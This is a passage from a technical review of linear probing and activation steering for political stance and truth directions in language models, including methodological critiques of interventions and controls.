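Part of the mean difference's advantage may come from its longer push. Marks and Tegmark scaled each direction so that adding it shifted the head's score for the average false statement to its score for the average true one. If $D$ is the distance between the two mean states and $\varphi$ is the angle between the direction and the mean difference, this rule gives a push of length $D\cos\varphi$. The mean difference gets the full distance, while a direction 60° away from it gets half. A short push could be enough if the model uses that direction, so the rule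 isn't unreasonable, but comparing the directions at equal lengths would show how much of the advantage remains.

The rule also uses the true and false means to set the size and sign of every push, so the intervention used labels even though the CCS direction was trained without them.

### Political perspective and opinion

Studies of political opinion are closer to stance, and the main ones from 2025 and 2026 used labels. Kim, Evans and Schein (2025), in *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, prompted three 7-billion-parameter models to write as each of 552 American politicians. Their labels were DW-NOMINATE scores, which place politicians on a liberal–conservative scale according to their votes. They trained a separate linear probe on the output of each attention head, a component that passes information between tokens, rather than on whole hidden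 states.

They then had the models write statements on nine issues, and at every generated token they changed the output $x$ of the 16 to 96 most predictive attention heads:

$$x' = x + \alpha\,\hat{\sigma}\,\hat{\theta}$$

Here $\hat{\theta}$ contains the trained weights and $\hat{\sigma}$ is the standard deviation of the activations. Varying $\alpha$ from −30 to 30 produced 1,134 texts, and GPT-4o rated the political slant of each. Its ratings agreed closely with those of ten human judges. With at least 64 attention heads changed, the correlation between $\alpha$ and slant was 0.607 for Llama-2, 0.396 for Mistral and 0.381 for Vicuna.

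The directions do affect what the models write, though not very strongly for two of the models. The effect held for a car workers' strike that took place after Llama-2's training data ended, so it does not depend on memorised positions. On gun control and climate change, texts pushed towards the liberal end were also much longer. Beyond ±30, the texts became incoherent.

*Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) applied a similar method to LLaMA-3.1-8B, changing 256 attention heads at once. These changes moved the model's average position on a political-compass test in the intended direction across 11 rewordings of the prompt.

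In *The Amplifying Mirror*, Tam (2026) worked with whole hidden states and 190,491 tweets by members of Congress, each labeled with its writer's party. At layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a head trained by logistic regression separated the parties with an AUROC of 0.945, compared with 0.715 for the mean difference. Tam infers that the model represents partisanship along several dimensions. That may be right, but one stance dimension and an overlapping feature can produce the same kind of gap, as the example with $n$ and $t$ shows.

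Tam steered the model's completions of 150 prompts by adding the direction the head had learned. After "Medicare for All would", steering left produced praise for a "more equitable and effective" system, and steering right produced "a nightmare for taxpayers". The model also attributed invented quotations to real politicians.

Tam describes the stance reversals as reliable, but the published examples are more mixed. After "Repealing Obamacare would", pushes in both directions produced arguments against repeal. After "Packing the Supreme Court would be", the leftward push produced a warning about packing the court, which is not the expected partisan reversal. The direction clearly influences the text, but it seems to carry each party's vocabulary and favourite authorities as much as a position on each policy. This is to be expected, since the labels record who wrote a tweet rather than what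 it supports.

### When the output changes for another reason

A large enough push in almost any direction will disturb a model, and Tam's pushes were 15–30% as long as the hidden state. The left and right pushes had different effects, which is evidence that they did more than disturb the model, but this doesn't show how unusual the direction is. The council should repeat the test with perhaps 100 random directions, using pushes of the same length, and count how many change the replies as much. Hidden states hardly vary along most random directions, so the council should also test a few directions for real but irrelevant properties, such as the topic of the comment.

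A correlated feature can pass that test. Marks and Tegmark trained a mean-difference direction on text that varied in probability but was neither true nor false. Heads trained on this text were poor judges of truth, worse than chance on some datasets. Yet on the 13B model the direction had effects of 0.70 and 0.54 on the Spanish statements, far larger than those of the CCS direction from number comparisons. They suggest this is because true statements in that set are nearly always the more probable ones (the correlation between truth and probability is 0.95). In negated versions of the same statements, the correlation is −0.89, so repeating the intervention there would help separate truth from probability.

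Off-target measures can reveal such features. If the council pushes along its supposed stance direction, the model's answer about the four-day week should change, but not its answers about the comment's tone or the same resident's view of dog licences. The combined probability of "right" and "wrong" should also stay high, because a shift towards some unrelated word would mean the push had disrupted the model.

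The hardest false positive to notice comes from a normally inactive pathway. Emneby and colleagues cite a warning by Makelov and colleagues (2024) that interventions can activate such pathways by producing values that never occur naturally. Suppose the first number in a hidden state is 1 for supporters and −1 for opponents, but later layers ignore it. The second number is always zero, though later layers would respond if it changed. The direction (0.71, 0.71) separates supporters from opponents perfectly. Replacing an opponent's value along this direction with a supporter's moves the opponent's state from (−1, 0) to (0, 1). The reply then changes because the second number is no longer zero, even though the model never used the stance stored in the first.

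Emneby and colleagues limit this risk by copying only values that real texts produce. That isn't enough in the example, where copying a natural value along the direction still produces an unnatural state. Deleting directions without variation before the exchange would help, because only (1, 0) would remain, and an exchange along it would correctly have no effect.

### When nothing changes

An intervention can also fail even when the model uses the concept, probably most often because the model also stores the information elsewhere. Tigges and colleagues showed this by giving Pythia-2.8B stories in which one character loves parties and another hates them, and having it predict how one of them would feel about an invitation.

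| Values replaced | Change in the model's preference |
|---|---|
| The phrase and its commas | −75% |
| The phrase only | −38% |
| The commas only | −37% |

The commas, which have no sentiment of their own, mattered as much as the words before them. When Tigges and colleagues put 22 tokens of irrelevant text after each phrase, the full stops ending the phrases mattered 15% more than the phrases. In the council's test, later layers could get the resident's stance from punctuation inside the comment, so changing only the state at the answer word might have no effect.

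A push can also fail because it is applied at the wrong layer. Kim and colleagues found that pushes in the early to middle layers worked, while those in the middle to last layers had almost no effect. Tam chose layer 18 of 32 partly because a push at the last layer would have no later computation through which to affect the text.

Removal is especially prone to false negatives. Tam removed the partisan direction and still got "a step back for patient care and physician autonomy" for Medicare for All, and left-leaning completions for other prompts. Partisanship may occupy other directions, or reappear in later layers from another copy. The lean may also be spread through the model's weights. Removing a separating direction would leave traces in any case, as removing $n$ did in the example.

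Before concluding that the model doesn't use stance, the council should run the same intervention with a mean-difference direction computed from its audit labels. If only the mean-difference direction changes the replies, the problem is the unlabelled direction. If neither changes them, the problem is more likely the choice of layer or token. Emneby and colleagues took the 100 components that their unpenalised head weighted most heavily and searched for any combination of them that affected the output. They found none, which is much stronger evidence than one failed intervention.

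### Which purposes need an intervention

The council doesn't need these tests to sort comments. A direction that the model doesn't use is still useful if its readings match the audit labels on every kind of comment that matters. The council still needs the audit even if pushing along a direction changes the model's output, because that direction may classify poorly. Pushing along the direction for probable text changed the model's judgements of truth, but the direction was bad at classifying truth. In the two-feature example, the best direction for changing stance misclassified half the comments.

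Researchers need an intervention if they want to change what the model writes, or to claim that it answered as it did *because* of the stance read by the head. They also need one to study the model's own stance, where pushing the hidden states along the direction can at least narrow down whose opinion the direction carries. After each push, they would ask the model what the resident thinks of the four-day week and what its own view is. If only the answer about the resident changes, the direction does not measure the model's own stance, however well it separates the statements. If both answers change, the direction might carry general approval of the policy, and the researchers would need prompts in which the resident and the model disagree.
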